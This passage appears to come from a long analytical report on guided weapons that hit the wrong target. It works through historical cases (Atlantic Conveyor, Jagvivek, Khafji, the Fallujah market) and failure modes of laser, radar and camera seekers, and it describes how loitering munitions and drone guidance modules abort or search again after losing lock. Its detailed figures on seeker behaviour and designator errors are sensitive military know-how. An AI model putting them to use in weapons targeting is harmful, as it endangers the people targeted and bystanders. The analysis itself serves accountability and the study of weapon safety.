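The identity of the designated ship is less certain than the Royal Navy's account suggests. The crew of Hermes reported that evening that the Argentines had fired both Exocets at their ship, according to the archive summary of a signal in the Ministry of Defence's Falklands papers. Two days later Peter Lindsey, a petty officer on Ambuscade, wrote to his parents that his ship's decoy rockets had diverted an Exocet, which then hit the Atlantic Conveyor. Royal Museums Greenwich holds the letter. Brooks found that the two warships lay on the same line of sight, which explains why both captains thought they were the target.

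The pilots saw only echoes on a radar screen. Brooks concludes that they most probably chose Hermes because it was the bulkier of the two large ships. But Hermes and the Atlantic Conveyor were on the same course and showed the aircraft the same side, so the pilots could have chosen the merchant ship without knowing it. In that case the missiles would have hit the designated object.

Brooks also suggests why the seekers locked onto the Atlantic Conveyor rather than Hermes. Ships were supposed to turn end-on to a missile to return a smaller echo. Hermes instead ordered the Atlantic Conveyor onto a course of 040 degrees, possibly because someone garbled an instruction to turn 40 degrees to port. By Brooks's account, the merchant ship was almost side-on when the missiles searched again.

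The Board of Inquiry's finding, as Think Defence quotes it, fits this only in part. It describes the ship as in a port turn and "passing through approximately 90 degrees" when the missiles hit. If this was the ship's heading, and the missiles were still flying at about 130 degrees, the ship lay 40 degrees off their line. It was 212 metres long and 28 metres wide, so from the missiles' direction its apparent width was:

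212 × sin 40° + 28 × cos 40° ≈ 158 metres

Fully side-on, the ship would have presented a width of 212 metres. It was still turning, so when the seekers selected it a few seconds earlier, it showed even less of its side. It may still have returned a stronger echo than Hermes did from the bow, since the strength of an echo depends on a ship's shape as well as its width. But the difference between the two was probably smaller than "almost side-on" suggests.

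A missile defect is an unlikely explanation, because the Board found that two Exocets hit the ship, and two random faults would hardly have sent both to the same place. The missiles flew so close together that one television monitor on Brilliant showed both, so their seekers had nearly the same arrangement of chaff and ships in front of them.

Nobody who noticed the error could correct it. The pilots had already turned for home, and an Exocet flies five miles in about half a minute. Brilliant's weapon systems tracked both missiles all the way in, but the missiles were out of range.

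### The Jagvivek, 12 December 1988

Nobody disputes the intended target in the second case. On 12 December 1988, during an exercise off Hawaii, a US Navy F/A-18 from the carrier USS Constellation launched a Harpoon with no explosive warhead at a hulk, an old ship the Navy had set out as a target. The missile instead hit the Jagvivek, an Indian freighter bound for Singapore, near the radio room. The Los Angeles Times article *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reported that it killed a 36-year-old crewman.

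According to a Navy statement carried in Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988), the pilot had fired so close to the freighter's path that the seeker guided on the freighter "instead of the original target". The seeker was meant to find an empty hulk, but it could search only for a ship, and the freighter also fit that description.

A Navy spokesman, Petty Officer Paul Floyd, said that the freighter had "diverted" the missile, which could mean that the seeker locked on to the hulk and then switched to the freighter. The written statement fits better with a seeker that found the freighter first and never locked on to the hulk. The error would then be a wrong first lock, similar to that of the Ukrainian system that moves its lock to whatever car it recognises near the pilot's mark.

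The Navy said that the freighter Jagvivek was in restricted waters. Floyd added that the Navy had given notice of the exercise four days earlier and routinely surveyed the area thoroughly before firing. But the ship's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said that the missile range had given him a course to steer and had told him 40 minutes before the strike that he was out of the danger area. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that Navy officials could not confirm this.

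Floyd gave the missile's speed as 684 miles an hour and its nominal range as 65 miles, so the flight lasted at most about 5.7 minutes. A freighter sailing at 15 knots moves about 1.6 miles in that time. The Jagvivek therefore cannot have strayed far into the missile's path after launch, and a correct plot of nearby ships at the moment of firing would have shown it close by. If Mirchandani was right, the people running the range misjudged the danger area or lost track of the ship. Even if the Navy was right and the ship was somewhere it should not have been, the survey should have found it.

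The pilot could not have checked the target by eye. Floyd said the missile was launched beyond visual range of both ships, and he did not know whether the pilot saw the impact. Hitting the hulk and not another ship therefore depended on a procedure for keeping other ships out of the basket. US policy still relies on this safeguard for missiles of this kind.

The official account is limited because the Navy gave it the day after the strike, when its investigation had only begun. Deseret News gave the freighter's length as 250 feet and the Los Angeles Times as 550, so it is hard to judge whether the seeker locked onto the freighter because its echo was larger or because it was the first one it found.

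### The Maverick near Khafji, January 1991

The Maverick, an air-to-ground missile, is more like today's drones because it has a camera in its nose. The pilot sees the camera's picture on a cockpit screen, places a marker over the target, commands a lock and checks that the missile is holding the right spot before firing. After launch, the missile steers itself and the pilot cannot correct it.

The version in this case had an infrared camera, which shows hot objects against a cooler background. A simple contrast tracker draws a small window around the marked spot and picks out the pixels that are clearly hotter than their surroundings. It then aims at their centre:

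centre = sum of the positions of the hot pixels / number of hot pixels

If a vehicle fills pixels 10 to 19 along one line of the picture, its centre is at 14.5. If another hot object filling pixels 22 to 31 enters the tracking window, the tracked centre moves to 20.5, in the cold gap between the two. As the missile gets closer and the gap widens, the window can no longer hold both objects, and the tracker may end up following the wrong one. A contrast tracker follows only a bright or dark patch, which could be a tank, a truck or a burning wreck, whereas today's learned trackers compare much richer features.

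On the night of 29–30 January 1991, Iraqi armour crossed from Kuwait into Saudi Arabia and met a Marine unit called Task Force Shepherd. According to an official U.S. Marine Corps history, an Air Force A-10 attack jet working with a Marine ground controller fired an infrared Maverick missile that destroyed a LAV-25, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, and killed seven Marines.

According to another U.S. Marine Corps account, in the minutes after the explosion the Marines first considered whether an enemy tank had fired on the LAV, but a sweep of the desert with thermal sights showed no Iraqi vehicles nearby. Captain Michael Shupp, a company commander, had seen one A-10 drop a flare and a second fire its missile before the LAV exploded.

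About an hour earlier, the Marines had lost another vehicle to their own fire. The U.S. Marine Corps' *The Battle of al-Khafji* recounts that a crew received permission to fire an anti-tank missile at what it took for an enemy vehicle but was in fact a Marine one. This was a misidentification, since the missile struck the vehicle the gunner had aimed at. In an interview in the Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991*, the division's commander, General Myatt, treated both losses as fratricide, the killing of soldiers by their own side. The term fairly describes the deaths, but it groups together two quite different failures.

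### Malfunction, distractor or wrong lock

The investigation placed the LAV about 6,000 metres from the pilot's intended target, according to the Marine history. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* reports that, in the Pentagon's final tally of friendly-fire incidents, the Maverick "apparently lost its lock" on an Iraqi target and "went awry". The tally lists this incident separately from ten strikes in which US aircraft attacked friendly troops by mistake. Time instead reported that the LAV stood between the A-10 and an Iraqi tank, and that its hot exhaust diverted the missile.

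Time's explanation describes a distractor, so the LAV would have had to appear in the seeker's picture together with the tank. A Maverick's picture is only a few degrees wide. Suppose that the tank was 10 kilometres from the aircraft, with the LAV on the same line but 6 kilometres nearer. The angle between them depends on the aircraft's height:

| Height of the A-10 | Angle between the LAV and the tank |
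|---|---|
| 300 m | 2.6° |
| 1,000 m | 8.3° |
| 3,000 m | 20.2° |

Only a very low aircraft would have had both vehicles in view. If the A-10 was higher, the missile must first have stopped following the tank and turned well away from it, which fits the Pentagon's description better. The third possibility is that the pilot locked on to the LAV from the start, believing it was the Iraqi tank. An error of 6 kilometres is large but possible at night, when a screen shows little except hot spots.

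A missile that fell out of control would have been very unlikely to hit a vehicle. If it came down at random within one square kilometre, it would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting a particular vehicle that covers 20 square metres, and a 1 in 2,500 chance of hitting any of twenty such vehicles. The seeker therefore probably locked onto the LAV after losing the tank, or had been tracking the LAV all along. This isn't proof, because the public hears of stray missiles mainly when they kill someone, and many others land unnoticed in empty desert.

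This was a wrong-object strike unless the pilot had locked on to the LAV by mistake. It was a track swap only if a working seeker moved from the tank to the LAV, and the evidence does not establish that. "Lost its lock" could mean that a component failed, smoke obscured the target or the tank was too cool to stand out.

Counting a malfunction as a swap would misrepresent the risk. A component is about as likely to fail when the target is a lone tank as when it is in a column, but a swap requires another object that can attract the tracker. The Ukrainian trial with one armoured vehicle had no such object. Better parts and inspection prevent malfunctions, while preventing swaps requires better tracking or a rule against firing when similar vehicles are close together.

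*Liberating Kuwait*, a Marine Corps history, reports that General Boomer, the senior Marine commander, ordered an investigation into how to prevent further deaths from friendly fire in general. The team finished its report before the invasion of Kuwait, and the Marines carried out its recommendations.

### What pilots could recognise

A pilot can check a lock only as well as the picture allows. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined this in its review of the 1991 air campaign, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997). The review is the unclassified version of a secret report from July 1996. According to the GAO, the Pentagon had declassified about 85% of the secret material.

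A 1996 GAO summary, also titled *Operation Desert Storm*, contains the main findings on recognition. Pilots said they were sometimes unable to distinguish a tank from a truck, or an intact vehicle from one that an earlier attack had wrecked. Clouds, rain, fog, smoke and even high humidity seriously affected infrared, television-type and laser systems.

Distance made this worse. GAO's unclassified 1996 report, *Operation Desert Storm Air War*, explains that crews had trained to attack from low altitude but abandoned this early in the war. From medium and high altitude, they had to use their sensors at distances that were "not optimal" for identifying targets. At 5 kilometres, a vehicle 7 metres long covers 0.08 degrees, which is less than 3% of the width of a picture 3 degrees wide.

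At that size, a pilot can mark a hot spot without knowing what it is, and the lock can then hold steady on the wrong vehicle. A burning wreck may stand out better than an intact tank with its engine off.

Poor recognition also makes errors harder to detect after the strike. A pilot who cannot tell a tank from a truck before firing is unlikely to know which one the missile hit. The Marines discovered the Khafji error because the missile struck one of their own vehicles in front of witnesses.

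## Laser-guided weapons: spot jump, overspill and backscatter

The pilot of the A-10 near Khafji could not correct the Maverick after launch. With semi-active laser guidance, by contrast, a soldier or an aircrew has to hold the laser on the target until impact while the weapon homes on the reflected light. The laser and the weapon can come from different places. In the 1991 Gulf War, Buccaneer crews designated targets while Tornado crews released the bombs, according to The Gazette, Britain's official public record.

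Laser guidance dates from the Vietnam War and became very common. US forces used 622 precision munitions in Operation Deliberate Force, over Bosnia, and 567 of them were laser-guided bombs, according to Neuenswander's *Joint Laser Interoperability, Tomorrow's Answer to Precision Engagement*.

The laser emits very short infrared pulses in a set rhythm, or code, which Neuenswander likens to Morse code. The seeker ignores light with any other code, so several crews can work in the same area without a weapon switching to another crew's target. But the code identifies the laser, not the object. A designated truck, the wall behind it and a cloud of dust in front of it all return the same code. The seeker has no template to tell them apart, so it treats whatever returns enough of that light as the target.

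An identical truck parked alongside therefore won't draw the weapon away as long as no laser light falls on it. But if an image tracker aims the laser, any drift in the tracker also moves the laser spot, and the weapon follows the spot.

Most of the standard terms come from US military doctrine, particularly the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Laser Designation Operations* (1999). The Joint Chiefs merged that manual into a broader one in 2010. A later edition, *JP 3-09*, dropped the tactical detail on lasers because the individual services' publications cover it.

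### How much light lands on the target

A laser beam widens with distance. Designers give its spread in milliradians, and a spread of one milliradian adds one metre of width per kilometre. Tactical Air Command's *Laser Guided Bombs* (1985) used a one-milliradian beam as its example, which fills a three-metre box at three kilometres. A beam of 0.3 milliradians is much narrower:

| Distance | Width of the beam | Share of the light on a 2.3-metre target, beam centred | Length of the spot on flat ground met at 5 degrees |
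|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 0.6 m | over 99.9% | 7 m |
| 4 km | 1.2 m | over 99.9% | 14 m |
| 6 km | 1.8 m | 98% | 21 m |
| 8 km | 2.4 m | 89% | 28 m |
| 10 km | 3.0 m | 77% | 34 m |

The 2.3-metre square is NATO's standard stand-in for a vehicle. At 8 kilometres the beam is wider than the square, yet 89% of the light still hits it, because a beam is brightest in the middle and has no sharp edge. By convention, its width ends where the brightness has fallen to about 14% of the peak. If *w* is half that width and L is the side of the square, the share of light on the target is:

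share = [erf(L / (√2 *w*))]²

Here erf is the error function, a standard function for adding up the area under a bell curve.

In *Energy on Target Analysis for Laser Designators*, Bambha and Beekman (2017) of the US Army Research Laboratory calculated how far a designator can be from its target. The Army was developing lighter, less powerful designators, while NATO's standard required at least 50 millijoules per pulse. A proposed revision instead required 90% of the light to be on the target 95% of the time.

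Their calculation also allows for movement of the beam:

1. Choose a distance and lay a grid of 231 by 231 points over the square.
2. Centre the beam on each point in turn and add up the light that hits the square.
3. Keep only the points for which the total is at least 90%.
4. Add up the chance that the beam's movement puts its centre on one of those points.
5. Repeat at other distances until that chance is exactly 95%.

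A perfectly steady 0.3-milliradian beam passes the test out to 7.9 kilometres. If the beam wanders by a typical 0.07 milliradians, which is 28 centimetres at 4 kilometres, the limit falls to about 4.5 kilometres. Bambha and Beekman also give a simple approximation:

distance in km ≈ L / (4.47 × movement + 1.37 × half the spread)

With L in metres and the angles in milliradians, this gives 4.4 kilometres for the same beam. Movement has the larger multiplier, so a steadier mount can increase this distance more than a narrower beam can. The 1999 manual's rule of thumb is that the spot should cover no more than half the target's area. That would allow about 6 kilometres for this beam and target, which is too far if the beam wanders this much.

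Under the 95% rule, if the laser is on for 20 seconds, the light may be partly off the target for one second, and that could be the last second before impact.

### Overspill, underspill and spot jump

*Overspill* is light that hits something behind the target. *Underspill* is light that hits the ground or an object in front of it. The 1999 manual names two causes, a spot larger than the target and unsteady aim. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-09.3*, a manual on air attacks close to friendly troops, warns that light travelling beyond the target can reflect back to the weapon and cause "erroneous guidance".

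The angle of the beam decides how far away that light lands. An aircraft 4 kilometres from the target and 350 metres up looks down at about 5 degrees. On an upright surface facing the aircraft, its spot is 1.2 metres wide. On flat ground the same beam stretches along the line of sight:

1.2 / sin 5° ≈ 14 metres

A strip that long can cover two parked cars. A soldier designating from the ground works at a much shallower angle, so almost any light that passes the target travels a long way before it hits anything, and a bush or low rise in front of the target can intercept part of the beam.

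At the same 5 degrees, light that just clears the top of a 2.3-metre vehicle travels another 2.3 / tan 5° ≈ 26 metres before reaching the ground. This causes a *spot jump*, in which the spot moves from one surface to another without crossing the space between. The 1999 manual calls the underlying movement "spot jitter" and notes that it grows with distance. Jitter of 28 centimetres is harmless on a plain wall, but at the top edge of a vehicle it can move the spot back 26 metres and return it a moment later.

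The 1999 manual gives conflicting advice on where the operator should aim. It recommends the top third of the target in one place, because weapons usually arrive from above, and the centre in another, to avoid overspill. For the 0.3-milliradian beam at 4 kilometres, aiming at the middle of the top third sends about 10% of the light over the top even if the beam is steady. With a typical wander of 0.07 milliradians, the centre of the beam passes over the top in about one pulse in twelve. If the operator aims at the centre of the vehicle, overspill and a complete miss by the beam's centre are both almost impossible.

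A weapon's response to two laser spots depends on its seeker. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2010), the Hellfire missile homes in on the most distant spot in its view, to guard against underspill and protect the people with the designator. The seeker identifies the spot farthest along the beam by its light arriving last, because light reflected from an object in front of the target always takes a shorter route to the seeker than light that goes on to the target first.

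The same rule makes overspill more dangerous, because light from behind the target arrives later still. A small share of the beam may be enough to draw the missile, depending on the seeker's sensitivity and on the surfaces. The 1999 manual gives reflectances of 2 to 30% for dirty olive-drab metal and 30 to 70% for vegetation. If all the light that misses the target at 8 kilometres, 11% of the beam, hits a hedge that reflects half of it, the hedge returns about 5% of the beam. A vehicle that reflects 20% of the light that hits it returns 18% of the beam, but one that reflects 5% returns only 4.5%, less than the hedge.

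### Boresight error

A laser designator has a *boresight error* when the laser doesn't point exactly where the crosshairs in the operator's sight do. An error of half a milliradian moves the spot by 2 metres at 4 kilometres. With the crosshairs on the middle of the 2.3-metre vehicle, only about 0.2% of the light would hit it.

The operator might have no sign that anything was wrong, because the laser light is invisible to the naked eye. In 1985, according to Tactical Air Command, ground designators had no way to check or correct the alignment in the field. By 1999 some did, such as a night sight that lets the operator see where the laser points.

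Bambha and Beekman include boresight error in their "movement", which they treat as random and centred on the target. This suits a large group of designators, some misaligned to the left and others to the right. In a single attack, though, a misaligned sight shifts every pulse in the same direction, so the 95% figure no longer applies and the light may be off the target the whole time.

### Backscatter and locks on the designator

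*Backscatter* is laser light that smoke, dust or haze reflects back towards the seeker. The 1999 manual says that this reflection competes with the one from the target, so the seeker may try to lock onto the smoke instead. The attacking side can produce the smoke or dust itself. *JP 3-09.3* warns that dust from the first missile in a group can interrupt the laser light for the missiles that follow.

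Scattering can cause a false lock even on a clear day, mainly close to the designator, where the beam is narrow and most concentrated. This puts the designator and the soldiers operating it at risk. *JP 3-09.3* therefore tells aircrews to keep out of a wedge that has its tip at the target and extends 10 degrees either side of the line to the designator, because a weapon released inside it may have the designator in its field of view.

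The 1999 manual reports that laser spot trackers, sensors that show an aircrew where a laser is pointing, have sometimes shifted from the target to the designator even when the aircraft was in the recommended zone. Aircrews must therefore also confirm the target another way, for example from a description of it.

In 1985, Tactical Air Command suggested that someone who saw a bomb heading for the wrong place after a false lock might prevent an accident by turning off the designator. The 1999 manual recommends this only before release, because a bomb that loses the laser spot after release continues on its unguided path, which could end among friendly troops.

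### A spot that the weapon cannot see

The spot can also be on the right object but the wrong side. If the operator is north of a building and the bomb arrives from the south, the lit wall faces away from the bomb. The doctrinal term for this is the *podium effect*. According to the 1999 manual, it can happen when an aircraft launches a weapon and then turns, moving its laser spot to a side of the target that is out of the weapon's view.

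The weapon may then detect no laser light. The worse case combines the podium effect with overspill. Light that clears a 10-metre roof at a downward angle of 5 degrees lands about 114 metres beyond it, on the side from which the bomb is coming. The only spot in the bomb's view would then be on the ground or on another building.

The 1999 manual lists tunnel mouths, dark windows and the running gear of tanks as places that absorb laser light. For a tunnel, it advises the operator to aim slightly above the opening so that the weapon hits the lit rock. With laser guidance, the marked point can therefore differ from the target by design.

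Weapons also differ in how they react when the laser light disappears. *Joint Fire Support* says that a Hellfire searches again for light with its code, while the laser-guided Maverick disarms itself and flies over the target.

### The bomb that hit a market in Fallujah

The best-known case of a laser-guided bomb hitting the wrong place occurred in Fallujah, a city on the Euphrates west of Baghdad, during the 1991 war. British Tornados were attacking a road bridge when one bomb hit a crowded market. Residents said the raid took place on 14 February, while a British spokesman said it was on the 13th.

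*The Means and Methods of Attack*, the human-rights group Middle East Watch's study of the bombing, describes how the allies' account changed. On 16 February US and British spokesmen denied any bombing near Fallujah on the 14th, which could have been literally true if the raid was on the 13th. Later the same day, a senior allied commander confirmed that a British bomb had missed the bridge and hit the market.

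Group Captain Niall Irving of the Royal Air Force (RAF) gave the official explanation. He said several bombs had hit the bridge directly, but three "didn't guide for one reason or another". Two of those fell short into the river and the third veered "off towards the town". He did not name the part that had failed. The RAF Museum's later *British Military Aviation in 1991* also records a "guidance failure", and *When you cause unintended civilian casualties in a war*, a later article from the British Armed Forces Federation, attributes the strike to a malfunction in which at least one bomb failed to pick up the guidance. Both accounts are probably based on the RAF's own statement.

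The death toll is uncertain. The RAF Museum gives 130 killed and 78 injured, BAFF gives 50 to 150 killed, and residents told Middle East Watch that about 200 were killed.

The distances fit Irving's explanation better than a misplaced spot. A journalist who visited the site put the bridge 500 to 600 metres from the market, and a merchant there said 1.5 kilometres. From an aircraft 10 kilometres away, a pointing error of almost 3 degrees would be needed to move the spot 500 metres. That is 100 times the half-milliradian boresight error in the earlier example, and a crew would be very unlikely to overlook it. Overspill from an aircraft at that height would land much closer to the bridge.

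Loss of guidance alone does not explain all three failures either. Irving said that the pilots flew straight down the river so that an unguided bomb would fall short of the bridge or beyond it. Two of the three failed bombs fell in the river. The third went sideways, which suggests that something, such as a jammed fin, was pushing it. The push need not have been strong. Tornados on similar raids released their bombs from 20,000 feet, a fall of about 35 seconds. In that time, a steady sideways force of less than a tenth of the bomb's weight would move it 500 metres.

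Witnesses also describe more damage than one stray bomb would probably cause. A Sudanese worker said two bombs fell in the centre of the market, and the journalist saw a row of five- and six-storey apartment houses destroyed nearby. Hamid Mehsan, a merchant who lost a son, a brother and a nephew, believed the market had been the target, but a witness on the ground cannot tell a bomb that failed to guide from one aimed at the place it hit.

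If the RAF's account is right, the crew designated the bridge and the bomb was not tracking anything when it reached the market, so it hit the wrong object without locking onto it.

### Bombs that did not guide

Two days before the date that residents gave for the raid, Stars and Stripes (1991) had reported analysts' view that smart weapons went astray more often than officials generally acknowledged. Four RAF mission reports from that month, which Wilkins, in *Selected Tornado and Jaguar Mission Reports*, introduces, show what crews recorded when bombs failed:

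| Date in 1991 | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Road bridge north of As Samawah | 9 of 12 bombs guided |
| 5 February | Suspension bridge in As Samawah | All guided (number not given) |
| 8 February | The same suspension bridge | 9 of 12 guided; 3 fell short of the town |
| 13 February | Rail bridge west of Fallujah | First pair of aircraft: laser pod failed about 10 seconds before impact, and the bombs fell short on open ground. Second pair: 5 of 6 bombs hit |

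The last of these was a separate raid from the one that hit the market. Excluding the raid with no reported number and the bombs that lost their laser, 23 of 30 bombs (77%) guided. This is near the bottom of the 75 to 90% range that British defence officials gave the Financial Times. Editors chose these reports from a much larger set, so the figure is an illustration, not a measured rate.

In one of the eight failures the laser pod failed, and in another a bomb's tail unit did not open. The reports give no cause for the other six. None of them attributes a miss to laser light on the wrong surface. Several of the six unexplained failures could have had that cause, but a bomb that never detected the laser would leave much the same record.

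Records of civilian harm have a similar gap. Middle East Watch notes that more than 90% of the bomb tonnage in the war was unguided, so a crater near a bridge is weak evidence of a laser failure. It describes a daytime attack on a bridge in Samawah, about three weeks into the war, that killed more than 100 people. The RAF bombed a bridge in the same town on 5 and 8 February, but the two accounts may describe different raids. A witness saw one aircraft dive twice while another seemed to protect it, whereas the RAF sent four Tornados that released from 20,000 feet. The witness also could not have known what kind of bomb fell.

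An investigator would need to know where the laser light fell to attribute a death to overspill or a boresight error. The 5 February report mentions video from the laser pod, which helped to confirm that the bombs had hit. Such video shows where the crosshairs pointed, so if the sight was out of line with the laser, it would show the crosshairs on the bridge while the light fell somewhere else.

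## After lock is lost: abort, loiter or search again

Weapons that home with a camera or radar can lose their target, just as a Maverick or Hellfire can lose its laser light. The designers of any weapon that steers itself therefore have to decide what it does next. They have five main options:

| Response | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator | A working link and time to answer | The link fails or the answer comes too late |
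| Continue to the last known point | Only steering | A moving target has left, and something else may be there |
| Return to loiter | Enough fuel or battery, and an aircraft that can climb | The target escapes, or the operator later marks the wrong vehicle |
| Fly to a safe place or self-destruct | A place where an explosion harms nobody | Someone misjudged the place |
| Search again alone | Software that can recognise the target | The weapon locks onto a look-alike |

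Only the last response can lock the weapon onto a new object that no person has chosen.

Makers publish much more about how an operator cancels an attack than about how the weapon reacts when its lock fails. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) studied 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. Makers advertise that, with most such weapons, an operator authorises each strike, watches it over a two-way link and can call it off. Bode and Watts also found that gaps in the public data limit what outsiders can know about the quality of that control, and urged governments to release more technical detail, including how they train operators.

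### Wave-off and return to loiter

The Switchblade is a small, tube-launched loitering munition from the US company AeroVironment. Its "wave-off" feature lets the operator cancel an attack at any time, for example if non-combatants appear near the target, and then attack the same target or another one, according to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* adds that the operator can do this within seconds of impact.

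Miralles (2015), in *Multimode Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, a patent that belongs to AeroVironment, sets out how such a drone could work:

1. The drone circles while the operator watches the area.
2. The operator designates a target. The drone stores the point where it leaves the circle and starts to home.
3. During the dive, the software keeps checking for a command to cancel and for abrupt changes in the picture around the target.
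4. If it detects either, the drone climbs back to the stored point, from which its camera can see the target area again.

An abrupt change between frames could mean that something, such as a passing helicopter, has blocked the camera's view of the target, or that the tracker was following the wrong object. Checking for such changes suits sudden obstructions but would probably miss slow drift, which changes little from one frame to the next. It could also miss a swap between two identical trucks, since the picture may look much the same.

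In the patent, a drone that loses its link can either climb until it regains contact and then send the operator the pictures it stored in the meantime, or carry on and complete the attack. The patent describes an inventor's design, which the software in a fielded weapon may not follow. ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025) reports that AeroVironment's latest Switchblades keep the wave-off and add onboard tracking that works with poor communications. Neither feature shows whether a Switchblade that loses its link in a dive breaks off or finishes the attack.

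According to Miralles, the drone needs an abort command about two seconds before it reaches the target, and a human operator may take another 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to react, so a decision that starts three seconds out may be early enough. At the patent's speeds of 50 to 120 knots, three seconds is 77 to 185 metres. With the wide-angle camera of the earlier examples, a five-metre vehicle is about 21 pixels wide at 77 metres, compared with 3 pixels at 500 metres. The operator can therefore start a dive just to get a better look, as the patent describes. Each aborted dive drains the battery, and Miralles expects a drone of one to two kilograms to have a total flight time of about 10 to 30 minutes.

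Larger munitions have more time. The Harop, from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), can stay in the air for nine hours. If the situation changes before impact, the operator can break off the dive and use the Harop against other targets, according to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022). The operator can also send a second Harop to film the result, which could show that the first hit the wrong object. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) advertises an "attack and abort capability" under remote human supervision, but it does not cover the loss of a track during the dive. Janes quotes IAI as offering operators of the smaller Mini Harpy control "up to the last moment". If the two-second figure in the AeroVironment patent is any guide, that moment comes some distance before impact.

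According to *About Loitering Munitions*, from the Israeli company UVision, the operator of a Hero munition can return it to loitering, choose a different target, attack the same target later or end the mission. Shephard Media's *Hero loitering munition air-launched from helicopter in US Army demo* reports that after an abort the Hero-120 can go back to loitering automatically, or return to a recovery area and land by parachute with its warhead secured. The War Zone's *Flying a Suicide Drone* describes loitering munitions as guided missiles that can be "un-fired". US Marines practised attack-and-abort runs with a model larger than the Hero-120, controlling it from a helicopter.

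UVision also lets one team launch a Hero and hand it to another, which then decides whether to continue or abort. The second team must know which vehicle the first team designated to judge whether the lock is still on the right one.

In all these descriptions, an operator decides to stop the attack. It is not public whether a Harop or a Hero breaks off by itself when its tracker fails, or how long it takes to do so.

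### Missiles with search limits or a cable

A fast missile cannot circle and wait, so its designers limit it in other ways. Brimstone, a British missile, finds armoured vehicles with a radar seeker. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) describes how crews entered the target's position and set where the missile should start searching, stop searching and destroy itself. Between the start and stop points, the missile looked for a vehicle without help. CSIS calls the permitted area a "kill box" and notes that the pilot can instead designate a particular target before release.

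The limits control where the missile may lock on, but not which vehicle it selects there. In one mode for attacking columns, each missile takes a different vehicle according to its place in the line, so the crew designates only the column. If the radar misses one vehicle, a count from the front would be off by one for every vehicle behind it.

In 2005 trials, the Royal Air Force (RAF) fired 22 Brimstones and scored 21 hits. Mulholland does not explain the one failure or define a hit, so a strike on a vehicle next to the intended one may have counted. His slides also do not show whether a missile that loses a vehicle it has begun to track resumes its search before the stopping point. They list a data link among future improvements, which implies that crews at the time could not correct the missile after launch.

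With Spike, a missile family from the Israeli company Rafael, the gunner can correct the missile's aim in flight. FlightGlobal describes three ways to launch the helicopter version, Spike-ER. In the simplest, the gunner locks on and launches, and the missile guides itself. In another, the gunner locks on, launches and then moves the aim point while watching the seeker's picture, which arrives through an optical fibre that radio jamming does not affect. In the third, the gunner launches before locking on. Moshe Cohen, a Rafael consultant, said that gunners can use the picture to change targets as the situation develops. A gunner who notices a swap can therefore put the lock back on the designated vehicle.

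A longer-range version, Spike NLOS, replaces the fibre with a wireless link. It reaches up to 32 kilometres, and the operator can change or abort the mission in flight, according to Lockheed Martin's *Spike NLOS*. Its behaviour if both the link and the lock fail is not public.

### Modules for small drones

Makers of terminal-guidance modules advertise that their products can work without the operator. In June 2025 the Ukrainian company TAF Drones announced a module that takes over when jamming cuts the link and guides the drone to the target "Alone. Without you", as Kyiv Post quoted it. TAF also listed an ability to abort in mid-flight. Once the link is lost, only the software could trigger an abort, and TAF did not explain in its announcement what would make it do so. The module tracks moving targets from up to 150 metres. At its top speed of 120 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that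 distance in 4.5 seconds, which leaves little time to search again.

Latent AI's *Latent field tactical suite* (2026) describes a similar function, in which the operator locks a target and the drone completes the approach without operator input or outside communications. The brochure also says the operator "stays in control of the mission" when the target changes. Both claims can be true only if the target changes before the final approach.

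Teledyne FLIR, an American maker of thermal cameras and drone software, gives the fullest public account of how modules react to a lost track. According to its *Mission-Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, older modules fly straight at the target until impact or until the track fails, and have little ability to recover if it fails. If the autopilot then holds its last course, the drone will hit whatever is in its path.

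FLIR's newer software continually checks the tracker's confidence, the geometry of the attack and the drone's navigation. If a check fails, the drone can break off, reposition or wait, and then attack again. FLIR says the software can also recognise the target after something has hidden it completely. A function that would learn a new target's appearance as soon as the operator marks it is still in development. FLIR, which sells the product, gives no figure for how often the recovered target is the wrong one.

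### Two attacks that a person stopped

WhoWhatWhy's visit to The Fourth Law's test road near Kyiv shows how late an operator can intervene. A team member asked for an attack on an old Lada from 200 metres. The operator locked on, a green marker on the screen turned red, and the drone dived by itself. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, green on the company's TFL-1 module means that the pilot is tracking manually and red means that the software has taken over. The operator took back control just before impact, sparing the car for the next test.

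The operator could do this because the radio link worked. At the front, an entire dive from 200 metres could be within range of Russian jammers. The Fourth Law sells its module for those conditions, in which the drone can finish an attack that the operator cannot stop.

The other case was a real attack in Afghanistan, in which a Harrier pilot steered a laser-guided bomb away from its target. Britain released video of it in October 2009. AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009), based partly on an RAF briefing, gives the most detail. Special forces had tracked a Taliban commander for three weeks. The Harrier released two Paveway IV bombs at his car from 3.5 miles away. While they were in the air, the car stopped unexpectedly near a compound with about six people outside.

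The pilot began to drag the crosshairs, and with them the laser spot, away from the car while asking the ground commander who the people were. The ground commander could not link them to the insurgent, and the pilot guided the bombs to open ground, where they exploded without killing anyone.

The pilot started to move the laser before the answer came, which mattered because a falling bomb quickly loses its ability to change where it lands. Assuming for illustration that a bomb can accelerate sideways at 1 g, it can shift its point of impact by about 120 metres with five seconds left, but only about 20 metres with two seconds left. Miralles describes this limit as a cone that shrinks as the bomb falls. A guided bomb cannot climb out of the cone as a loitering munition can, so the pilot could choose only where it would explode.

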